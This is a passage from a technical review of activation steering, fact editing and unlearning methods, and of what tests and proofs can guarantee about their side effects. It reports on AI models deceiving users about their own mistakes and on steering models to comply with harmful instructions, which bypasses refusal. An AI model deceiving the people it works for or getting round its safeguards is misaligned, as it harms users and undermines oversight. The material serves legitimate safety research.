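The push has a length of 2.5 when the overlap is 0.6 and about 4.6 when it is 0.9. A longer push is more likely to disturb unprotected readers or move the activation outside its normal range.

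Each independent reader on the protected list removes one dimension from the available pushes. In the plane, protecting both b and c leaves no possible push. If c also read a third number, with weights (0, 0.6, 0.8), the push (2, −1.5, 1.125) would change a without changing b or c. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so an engineer can protect many readers at once.

The method is most suitable when the developer has a short list of behaviours that must not change and knows what the computations that produce them respond to in the shared representation. The second condition is hard to meet. In the forecasting experiments, probes trained on ordinary text were poor at predicting which behaviours steering would change, so steering at right angles to a probe's direction may still change the behaviour.

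### AlphaEdit: the same idea for weights

A fact edit adds a matrix Δ to a layer's weights, which changes the value for each key k by Δk. Suppose an edit should add u to the value for the key (1, 0) and leave the value for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. It can do this by adding u times each key's inner product with (1, −0.75) to that key's value, since this product is 1 for the first key and 0 for the second. As with the readers, this moves the side effect elsewhere, and the value for the key (0, 1) changes by −0.75u.

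Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, apply this to a very long list of keys:

1. Collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Find the directions that these keys use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues above 0.01.
3. Build a matrix P that removes those directions from any vector, and replace the edit Δ with ΔP.

If a key k lies entirely within the removed directions, Pk = 0, so the edit adds nothing to its value. The remaining directions are called the null space. ROME's covariance matrix only discourages changes along common key directions, whereas AlphaEdit prevents them. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates and any change to the values for keys from earlier edits.

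Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each of three models, in batches of 100. The table compares AlphaEdit with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts, by the percentage of tests in which the model preferred the right answer.

| Model | Edited facts, MEMIT | Edited facts, AlphaEdit | Neighbouring facts, unedited | Neighbouring facts, MEMIT | Neighbouring facts, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
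| Llama 3 8B | 65.7 | 98.9 | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | 98.6 | 99.8 | 83.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit did better in every comparison, and Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits. But the model's score on neighbouring facts fell by about 22 points, a large drop for a method whose central proof is that preserved knowledge does not change.

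*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains part of the gap. In a space of far fewer than 100,000 dimensions, 100,000 keys normally have at least a small component in every direction. The true null space then contains only zero, just as protecting both b and c left no room in the plane. AlphaEdit makes room by treating small eigenvalues as zero, so each edit leaks slightly into the facts it should preserve. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit had dropped the penalty for changing preserved facts, and BetaEdit restores it.

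A second criticism is that the projection has little effect. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that only a few dozen directions in Llama 3 8B exceed the default threshold, so P is almost the identity matrix. Switching the projection off made little difference, whereas changing the penalty on large updates mattered a lot, and the edits failed when the penalty was weak. Lowering the threshold so that P removed more directions protected neighbouring facts better but made many more edits fail, presumably because the new facts need some of the same directions.

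Their alternative gives each weight its own price. It adds the penalty

λ × (sum of F_ij Δ_ij²),

where F_ij is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to weight ij, measured on 1,000 MMLU questions. A weight that strongly affects those answers is expensive to change. In Llama 3 8B this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 73.3 to 75.7 percent, with edits succeeding as often as before. In Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B the gain on neighbours was below one point, though the edits carried over better to rewordings.

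Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original success rates at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer in only 48 to 49 percent of cases. The test compares two answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. GPT-J was back at 98 percent after 10,000 edits, so its earlier drop is unlikely to have come simply from a lack of remaining room. Llama 3 8B did not recover fully. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it had become worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

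The method also failed on Gemma-2-2B, where only 45 percent of edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra rescaling step after the MLP block, which AlphaEdit's equations do not account for. The method worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where 99.8 percent of edits succeeded and the score on neighbours fell only from 84 to 80 percent.

AlphaEdit is therefore a reasonable choice for up to two or three thousand edits in a model it has already been tested on. It does little to protect facts whose keys lie mostly along directions that are rare in the Wikipedia sample.

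### Choosing the cheapest push

Few developers can list every computation they want to protect. They can instead assign a penalty to movement in each direction and look for the change with the smallest penalty that still has the intended effect. Let d be the target direction and let the penalty for a change δ be δᵀΣδ, where the matrix Σ sets the penalties. The problem is to minimise δᵀΣδ subject to d·δ = 1.

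At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Σδ, must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, d. So δ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹d, and scaling it to meet the constraint gives

δ = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d),

with a cost of 1/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Suppose d = (0.8, 0.6) and Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the penalty δᵀΣδ weights squared movement along the first axis four times as heavily as along the second. Pushing along d itself gives a penalty of 4 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.36 = 2.92. To find the push with the smallest penalty and the same effect along d, we divide Σ⁻¹d = (0.2, 0.6) by dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 0.52. This gives δ = (0.38, 1.15) and a penalty of 1.92, about a third less. ROME's update has the same form, with the subject's key in place of d and the covariance of the keys in place of Σ.

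The formula also applies to the three readers. If Σ is the sum of r_k r_kᵀ over the readers to protect, the penalty is the sum of their squared shifts. The table shows three ways to move *a* by 2.

| Push | Shift in b | Shift in c | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.44 |
| (2, −1.5) | 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| (2, −0.59) | 0.73 | −0.59 | 0.88 |

Fully protecting b does more total damage than ignoring it. The change that does the least total damage disturbs both computations moderately. This works well if small shifts are harmless, but not if b controls refusal and must not shift at all.

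#### COAST

The cheapest push can be long. In the example with d = (0.8, 0.6), its length is 1.22 instead of 1. COAST, the method from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, therefore adds the condition that the activation keeps its original length. The developer chooses how closely the steered activation should align with d, as a cosine similarity α. With all vectors scaled to length 1, COAST looks for the activation x that minimises

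(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α.

It starts by rotating the original activation h straight towards d until the similarity reaches α. It then moves step by step to points that have a lower objective value and meet both conditions.

For example, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.6, and measure a change to h by the sum of its squared coordinates, with the second weighted nine times as heavily as the others. The direct rotation gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), for a weighted sum of 0.52. The unit vector with the same first coordinate that minimizes this sum is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which brings it down to 0.43. It keeps the second coordinate close to its original value and changes the third more.

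For Σ, COAST uses the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text, which penalizes movement more along directions where activations are usually large. This doesn't require a list of the computations that read the representation, but it assumes that heavily used directions are the ones that matter. A direction that matters only for rare inputs, such as harmful requests, could receive only a small penalty. The framework allows a developer to increase the penalty for changing chosen features.

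The researchers steered four models to comply with harmful instructions and measured accuracy on six small benchmarks. At the same success rate, COAST was up to 20 percent more accurate than plain addition. It also raised the success rate by up to 30 percent compared with Angular Steering, which rotates activations within one fixed plane. The comparison with direct rotation towards d, known as Slerp, is much closer. These are averages over different strengths, in percent:

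| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

So most of the advantage over addition seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, and little from the cost matrix. Slerp is simpler than COAST and nearly as good. COAST slows the model down by at most 4 percent, but with this choice of Σ there is little evidence that it is worth the added complexity.

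### Steering only where it is needed

A better direction still affects every input. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) keeps the steering vector and changes its strength from token to token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a gate for each steered layer, a small classifier that gives a number between 0 and 1:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

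For a method that adds a vector v at strength λ, the new activation is h + g(h)λv. If λv = (2, 0), the method adds (1.9, 0) to the activation of a token with w·h + b = 3, where g = 0.95, and (0.1, 0) to that of a token with w·h + b = −3, where g = 0.05.

To reduce toxic language, they trained the gates on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because they had no labels for single words. They then compared steering methods with and without the gates. For each, they used the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5 percent or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3 percent. The table shows the results for Contrastive Activation Addition, in percent.

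| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, plain | Toxicity, with DSAS | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, plain | MMLU, with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.0 |

The MMLU scores are nearly equal because of how the researchers chose the steering strengths. The gate lets the developer steer harder for the same amount of damage. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale. Without the gate, the model drifted into computer code. With the gate, it continued the story even when steered twice as strongly.

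The gate has to distinguish inputs that need steering from those that don't. If it can't, it outputs about 0.5 for every input, and the method steers all inputs alike, as ungated steering does. When the gate opens, the steering affects every computation that uses that activation, including those that control refusal or factual accuracy. The gate may also open at the wrong time, for instance when a moderator asks for a summary of an abusive message. Gates suit behaviours that appear in a small, recognisable share of inputs. If a planned fine-tuning run would strengthen an unwanted trait, preventative steering avoids the need to apply a vector when the model is in use.

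#### Correcting only dishonest tokens

A gate can also use the steering direction itself. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of each prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. A classifier trained on the activations from both versions gives the direction v and a boundary m between the two sets of activations.

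For each token they calculate the projection ρ = v·h. If ρ is at or above m, the token stays as it is. If it is below m, one method moves the projection to a fixed target s on the honest side. The other, mirror steering, adds 2α(m − ρ) to it, which at α = 1 reflects it across the boundary. With m = 1, s = 3 and α = 1, three tokens would change as follows:

| Projection before | Add 3 to every token | Move to target | Mirror |
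|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The two selective methods differ most for the middle token, which is only just below the boundary. This difference mattered in Llama, where activations from ordinary tasks tend to lie near the honesty boundary or below it, so moving them all to the target damaged answers unrelated to honesty. With mirror steering, open-ended answers beat the unsteered model's about 42 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss. Moving tokens to the target lowered this to about 9 percent, no better than uniform steering. In Qwen3.6-27B, where the boundary lay elsewhere, moving tokens to the target did preserve general abilities.

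Both selective methods greatly increased honesty. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6 to 81.2 percent with the fixed target and to 75.5 percent with mirroring, which is gentler but less effective.

Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players. The other players' share of wins rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with the fixed target and 80 percent with mirroring. This is evidence, as they argue, that the honesty direction works in new situations. But bluffing in a game is a legitimate use of deception, and a developer who wants to keep that ability would count the damage to it as a side effect. The boundary separates honest from dishonest activations, but not lying to a user from playing a part. Herbster and colleagues have not yet tested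 how the method affects refusal, which other steering vectors with harmless aims have weakened.

### Protecting neighbours during unlearning

Unlearning tends to damage a model's answers to harmless questions closely related to the forgotten material, even when the model keeps its general abilities. *RA²* (2026) reports the same pattern.

Entanglement-aware methods treat the parts of the forget set differently, depending on how closely they resemble the knowledge to be kept. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning*, calculate the cosine similarity between each forget example and the average of the retain set. They turn it into a weight,

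w_i = e^(k s_i) / (sum of e^(k s_j) over the batch), with s_i = e^(−cos_i),

and multiply the example's forgetting loss by w_i. The constant k controls how unequal the weights are. For two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, k = 1 gives weights of 0.38 and 0.62, while k = 5 gives 0.08 and 0.92. The example that most resembles the retained knowledge gets the weakest push.

Their reason is that a model retrained without the forget set could often answer such an example from what it learned elsewhere. They also have another language model write the kind of wrong answer a model would give if it had never seen the material. They use the loss on that answer to judge when forgetting has gone far enough. It isn't clear exactly how this works, because in the explanation the penalty applies when the real answer has become less likely than the invented one, but in the written algorithm it applies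 in the opposite case.

The method was tested on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, using the small model Phi-1.5. The table shows the results of adding it to NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. Forget quality runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model matches a retrained one.

| Share of authors forgotten | Forget quality, before → after adding the method | Utility on other questions, before → after |
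|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.919 → 0.990 | 0.438 → 0.461 |
| 5% | 0.088 → 0.793 | 0.416 → 0.426 |
| 10% | 0.00003 → 0.396 | 0.420 → 0.421 |

The new weights mostly make the model more like a retrained one, and they improve retained knowledge only a little. With plain gradient ascent, forget quality stayed close to zero at 5 and 10 percent even with the new weights.

Whether the weaker forgetting is a problem depends on the goal. When the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors, adding the researchers' method raised the overlap between its answers and the deleted ones from 0.28 to 0.34. The retrained model's overlap was 0.42, so by that standard the original method had removed too much. That standard suits a private biography better than dangerous knowledge. A passage on making a pathogen more infectious could closely resemble ordinary virology, in which case the method would push it the least.

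Other methods try to avoid this problem by separating the two kinds of knowledge. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a training term that pushes activations for forget texts away from those for retain texts. In the best case, it cut a measure of entanglement by 88 percent, from 92.2 to 11.1, without making the model worse on retained material. Doing this before unlearning, with no forgetting term, also made a standard unlearning method work better. This agrees with the finding that separating knowledge during training makes later unlearning less damaging, and it can be done with a model that is already trained. *RA²* instead draws activations for forget texts towards nearby retained ones, so that later layers can still use them.

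Both approaches need examples of the neighbours. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) describes a method that chooses which neighbours to train on as unlearning proceeds. This may help developers who don't know in advance where the damage will appear, but earlier attempts to fix one set of failures seemed to move the damage to other questions.

### Changing the hub or a single reader

All the methods for choosing a push have trouble separating two readers that share a direction, as reader a and the contractions reader do in the original example. The engineer can instead leave the activation alone and add 2 to reader a's result, without changing the results of the contractions reader or readers b and c.

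The drawback is that the model's related answers don't change to match. If the hub represents a country and the engineer changes only the computation that looks up its capital, the model will give the new capital but keep the old language and continent. Shi's fine-tuned models failed in a similar way, giving a new fact when asked directly but missing most of its consequences.

So the choice depends on how many readers' results should change. If most should, as when a company has moved to another country, it makes sense to change the hub. If only one should, as when a model's greetings are too stiff, it is better to change that reader. In intermediate cases, an engineer can change the hub and cancel the effect on the readers whose results should stay the same. Adding (2, 0) to the activation and subtracting 1.2 from reader b's result changes a's result by 2 and leaves those of b and c as they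 were, which no change to the activation alone could do.

In a real model, the engineer first has to find the reader, meaning the component that uses the shared representation. That reader may be one of several routes to the same answer, as in two of He and Wu's small models, and changing it alone might then have little effect on the behaviour. A change to an early reader can also spread, just as a change to the shared representation does, because later layers can read its result. Readers close to the output are therefore safer to change.

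## What can be guaranteed about the spread

Tests and forecasts can miss side effects, so developers may want a guarantee about a change to a shared representation. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish a limit on how far a change spreads, show that no change can alter one computation that uses the representation without altering another, or establish the least damage a change will do. Testing supports a weaker guarantee about how often failures occur.

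### A ceiling on every reader's shift

A change δ shifts the result of a linear reader by r_k·δ. If θ is the angle between the two vectors,

|r_k·δ| = ‖r_k‖ ‖δ‖ |cos θ| ≤ ‖r_k‖ ‖δ‖,

because |cos θ| is never more than 1. A reader of length 1 therefore can't shift by more than the length of the push. In the example with three readers, the push (2, 0) gives a ceiling of 2 for each of them, while the actual shifts were 2, 1.2 and 0.

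The ceiling is usually far above the actual shift. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, so an unrelated reader shifts by about 1/64 of the ceiling. To guarantee from length alone that no reader of length 1 shifts by more than 0.1, the engineer must keep the push no longer than 0.1, which also limits the reader they want to move to a shift of 0.1.

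For a nonlinear network f, the equivalent is a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that

‖f(h + δ) − f(h)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖

for every activation h and change δ. The simplest way to find K for a chain of layers is to multiply the layers' own bounds. If each of 30 layers can at most double a change, K is 2³⁰, or about a billion.

A change can grow by the full product of the layers' bounds only if every layer stretches it as much as that layer can, which may be impossible. Suppose one layer multiplies the first number of an activation by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every change at its original size.

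Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how loose such bounds can be. They trained language models with 145 million parameters while limiting the size of the weights. A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21.2 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. That model's largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160.

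They also had to modify the attention layers, because standard ones have no bound that holds for all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the bound for attention grows with the length of the text and the size of the activations. Bounds for a small region around one activation can be tighter, but they cover only inputs that stay in that region.

### Readers that no push can separate

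If two readers have the same direction r, as those for greetings and contractions do, every push δ shifts both of their inputs by r·δ, so no push can change one input without changing the other. If the second reader's direction is 3r, its shift is always three times as large. If the readers apply different nonlinear functions to r·h, their outputs may change by different amounts, even though both still receive the same input.

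Each protected reader adds one equation, r_k·δ = 0, so m independent readers (none of them a weighted sum of the others) leave d − m free dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 independent protected readers, 3,596 dimensions remain free.

If the target is a weighted sum of the protected readers, no push can change its reading without changing at least one of theirs, even if there are free dimensions. For example, let the target be a = (1, 1, 0) and protect b = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 1, 0). One dimension remains free, but a = b + c, so any push that keeps the readings of b and c fixed also keeps the reading of a fixed. In general, a push that preserves the protected readings can act only on the part of a at right angles to all the protected readers. If that part has length 0.1, changing a's reading by 1 takes a push of length at least 10.

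A similar limit applies to weight updates. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged, to first order, only if it is at right angles to all those examples' gradients. Their measure of angles accounts for how the optimiser scales each weight. If the forget set's gradient is a weighted sum of the retained examples' gradients, no such update can cause forgetting, to first order.

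One unlearning method removes the part of each update that conflicts with the gradients for retained data. On one measure, adding it to an existing method improved forgetting by up to 62 percent and retention by up to 31 percent. But it calculates those gradients from a small batch, so its guarantee covers only that batch, not all of the model's knowledge.

Even when a selective push exists, an engineer may not be able to recognise it in advance. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves, for its own model of activations, that the steering vector and the difference between contrasting examples don't determine whether a push helps the target more than it disturbs other concepts. That depends on angles assumed to be unobservable. The engineer can still measure the effects by running the steered model.

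#### Acting in context or downstream

The proof about shared directions assumes one activation and one δ. An engineer can avoid its conclusion by making δ depend on the input, for instance by changing the greeting direction only in prompts where contractions don't matter. This fails for a letter that needs a new greeting but must keep its old contractions. It also fails if the two kinds of prompt produce identical activations and the rule for choosing δ depends only on those activations.

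The engineer can also leave the shared representation unchanged and alter the result of one computation that uses it. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme version, which adds a vector just before the output matrix computes token scores. For a fixed text, this doesn't change the model's internal activations. But it can change the next token, which can change later activations when the model processes that token.

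### A floor on the damage

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) derive a minimum side effect for removing a concept from an image generator. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. For each prompt they record one activation, from a fixed layer and step. The activations for prompts that produce horses make up the model's "horse" region. Their theorem is

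γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | Share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts' regions, after widening all regions by the same radius |
| ε | Highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target |
| L | Largest change in the probability of drawing a concept per unit of distance between activations |
| γ | Average distance that the edit moves activations for prompts about other concepts |

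With ε = 0.05 and their estimate of 0.174 for L, the minimum γ for horse is 0.81 × 0.95/0.174, or about 4.4. For castle, whose κ is about 0.27, the minimum is about 1.5.

The proof has three steps:

1. For a prompt in the horse region, the edit must cut the probability of a horse from 1 to at most ε. The probability changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
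2. A share κ of the horse region overlaps with other concepts. The proof assumes that at least the same share of prompts about other concepts falls in this overlap, and that the edit moves their activations by at least as much.
3. Averaging over all prompts about other concepts, and counting the movement outside the overlap as zero, gives at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

#### The assumptions

The first step treats every prompt in the horse region as certain to produce a horse, but the definition requires only that a sampled image contain one. If the original probability of a horse is 0.6, the edit has to reduce it by only 0.6 − ε.

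Wang and colleagues estimated L by comparing different prompts, such as "horse" and "stallion", in the unedited model, but their proof compares the same prompt before and after the edit. An edit to later layers could stop the model from drawing horses without changing the recorded activation. They define L as a constant for the whole network to allow for such cases, but they did not estimate it for edited models.

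Their measurements of movement are more encouraging, but they are averages, which do not establish the minimum movement that the theorem needs for every prompt. Six methods for removing the concept of horses moved the activations for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units on average, more than the roughly 5.5 that the first step requires at ε = 0.05. All six moved the activations for related animals at least as much as those for castles and cars. TRUST, for example, moved horse prompts by 15.8, related animals by 8.8 and unrelated concepts by 3.1.

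The second step is the weakest. κ is a share of the horse region, while γ is an average over prompts about everything else. The experiments use 65 concepts, and horse has seven close neighbours among the other 64. Even if every prompt about those neighbours fell in the overlap, and no others did, the overlap would contain 7/64, or 11 percent, of the prompts, not 81 percent. If q is the actual share of prompts in the overlap, the supported limit is q(1 − ε)/L, which is about 0.6 at 11 percent, instead of 4.4.

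The proof also applies the minimum movement to activations near the horse region. But a donkey prompt with an activation in that area may never have produced a horse, so removing horses does not by itself require its activation to move. The edited model could respond to the word "donkey" and treat that prompt differently.

Finally, γ measures how far an activation moves, not whether the image gets worse. L limits how much that movement can change the image but does not guarantee any change, so a donkey's activation could move by 4.4 and still produce a good image of a donkey. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect damage when concepts overlap, but the evidence that damage occurs comes from the experiments.

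#### Horse, castle and thirteen methods

To estimate κ, Wang and colleagues ran 50 prompts for each concept through Stable Diffusion v1.4. They calculated the share of the target's activations that lay close to an activation from any neighbouring concept. Prompts about mares alone covered 78 percent of the horse activations, and adding ponies raised this to 81 percent. Castle's six neighbours, including fortress and palace, each covered 5 to 12 percent of the castle activations and together covered 27 percent.

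The next table compares five methods. "Blocked" is the percentage of direct requests that no longer produced the target, and "neighbours kept" is the model's success on neighbouring concepts afterwards, as a percentage of its original success.

| Method | Horse blocked | Horse's neighbours kept | Castle blocked | Castle's neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80.0 | 81.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
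| SalUn | 95.0 | 39.4 | 97.0 | 67.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 97.5 | 71.4 | 100 | 83.1 |
| STEREO | 100 | 14.7 | 100 | 32.0 |
| SEOT | 81.5 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 98.2 |

When the target was castle, the neighbours suffered less damage in every case, although STEREO still damaged them severely. SEOT removed castles almost completely with hardly any loss, and it did not measurably move the activations at a second layer the researchers checked. This suggests that an effective edit need not move the activations at every layer.

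SEOT still produced horses for 38.5 percent of indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", but castles for only 6.5 percent of the equivalent castle prompts. The castle figure means little, because the unedited model produced castles for only 9.5 percent of those prompts.

None of the thirteen methods blocked more than 90 percent of direct requests while keeping more than 80 percent of the neighbours, on average across dog, bear, horse, cat and castle (one method had no results for castle). TRUST came closest, blocking 94.2 percent of requests and keeping 76.4 percent of the neighbours. UCE blocked only 80.6 percent of requests but kept 88.6 percent of the neighbours, while STEREO blocked 99.8 percent and kept 18.0 percent. Twelve methods kept more than 85 percent of unrelated concepts, so most of the damage was to concepts close to the target. The task is difficult for existing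 methods, but these results don't rule out a better one.

The evidence that damage grows with κ is mixed. With STEREO, neighbours' activations moved 3.1 times as far when the target was horse as when it was castle, close to the threefold difference in κ. The other methods matched the predicted proportion less well. Across five further targets, κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, but the share of neighbours kept, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent.

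The κ of a concept can also vary with the step of image generation and the model. For "castle", it was 0.77 at an earlier step and 0.72 in a newer model, SDXL.

### Related limits for language models

Wang and colleagues suggest that similar limits may hold for language models, but they experimented only on image generators. A language model represents a concept at many token positions and layers, so a single recorded activation would miss even more of the possible routes. Researchers would also need a definition of preservation that covers facts and skills. The experiment with separated Wikipedia models supports the idea that overlap makes unlearning more damaging, but does not test this formula.

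#### When a training step must do harm

The closest theorem for language models is by Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*. It considers one small unlearning step, which has a maximum length and must raise the loss on the forget set by a chosen amount. Let s be that amount as a fraction of the most that any step of this length could achieve. To first order, every such step raises the average loss on the retain set if and only if

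cos θ > √(1 − s²),

where θ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients.

Suppose the maximum step length is 1, the forget gradient is (1, 0), and s = 0.6. The threshold is then 0.8. If the retain gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the step (0.6, −0.8) raises the forget loss by 0.6 and changes the retain loss by 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, a small improvement. If the retain gradient is about (0.9, 0.44), the same step is still the least harmful available, but it raises the retain loss by 0.19. Requiring only a tenth of the possible forgetting would raise the threshold to 0.995, so harm would be unavoidable only if the gradients were almost parallel.

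Chen and colleagues turned this into a method that stops when the next step must do harm. In Llama-2-7B, the method improved forgetting and average performance on retained data, even when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set. A variant meant to prevent any drop in performance on retained data still caused a slight one because the linear approximation was poor. A smaller step size fixed this. The theorem covers only one step at a time, and in their image experiments the conflict grew as unlearning went on. The theorem also concerns the average loss, so some retained examples can get worse while others improve.

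#### Missing data and shared information

Unlearning can also be impossible because the method has too little information. Suppose a model stores only the largest number in its training data. It stores 10 after training on either {5, 10} or {7, 10}. Retraining without 10 would give 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, but an unlearning method given only the model and the deleted number cannot tell which result to produce. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The problem does not arise if the method can use the retained data or if the model has memorised enough of that data.

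*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on the information a representation can retain after a concept is perfectly erased, and tests it on representations from GPT-4. If X is the representation and A is the concept, the limit is H(X|A) bits, the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. For example, eight equally likely representations carry 3 bits. If four concern viruses, erasing that distinction leaves at most 2 bits. If the same four are also the only ones in technical language, later computations can no longer use the erased representation to distinguish technical from plain language. The limit applies only to the erased representation, and the model may still have the information elsewhere.

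#### Stronger steering and lost ability

An earlier theorem, in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), covers steering. Under its assumptions, when the steering push is small, the wanted behaviour grows roughly in proportion to the push, while the loss of correct answers on unrelated questions grows with the square of the push. Halving a small push would therefore roughly halve the benefit and cut the loss to about a quarter.

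In the theorem, loss grows with the square of the push because the theorem assumes that the push affects unrelated answers randomly, so its first-order effects cancel. If the push changes the input to a computation that those answers depend on, the loss can grow in direct proportion to the push. Ong and colleagues measured side effects that were nearly linear and followed regular patterns, so the theorem probably underestimates the loss from weak steering for some behaviours.

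*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derived how steering strength changes the probability of each next token. In experiments on two Gemma-2 models, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect, although weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to that effect.

### What a clean test can guarantee

A developer can limit the failure rate without knowing anything about the inside of the model. If the model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

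p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 tests without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 percent. This is called the rule of three. A single failure in the tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent.

Detecting rare failures takes many more tests. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73 percent chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 prompts.

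Checking many behaviours also takes more tests. Dividing the 5 percent error allowance equally among 66 possible side effects changes the limit on each rate to ln(66/0.05)/n, or about 7.2/n. The developer then needs 720 clean prompts, instead of 300, to limit every rate to 1 percent at once. The developer can use the same prompts for all 66 behaviours if each prompt gives every behaviour a chance to appear.

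The guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are not 300 independent tests, and results on ordinary questions give little evidence about what happens when users search for jailbreaks. Grading errors also weaken the guarantee. If the grader misses half of all failures, finding none in 300 prompts bounds the true failure rate at about 2 percent instead of 1.

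An edit can also have a low overall failure rate and still seriously damage one subject. Suppose 1 percent of users' questions are about chemistry, and an edit breaks a third of those answers but nothing else. The overall failure rate is 0.33 percent, and a random sample of 300 prompts has a 37 percent chance of containing no failures. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about retained examples that resemble the forget set. The developer should therefore test subjects close to the edit's target separately. If 300 chemistry prompts produced no failures, that would put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate for chemistry.

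Even a 1 percent limit may be too high for an agent that performs many steps. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, a 100-step task has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. The limit also applies only to how often failures happen, not to how severe they are. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a test without failures is informative about total risk only when combined with an estimate of how much harm each failure would do.
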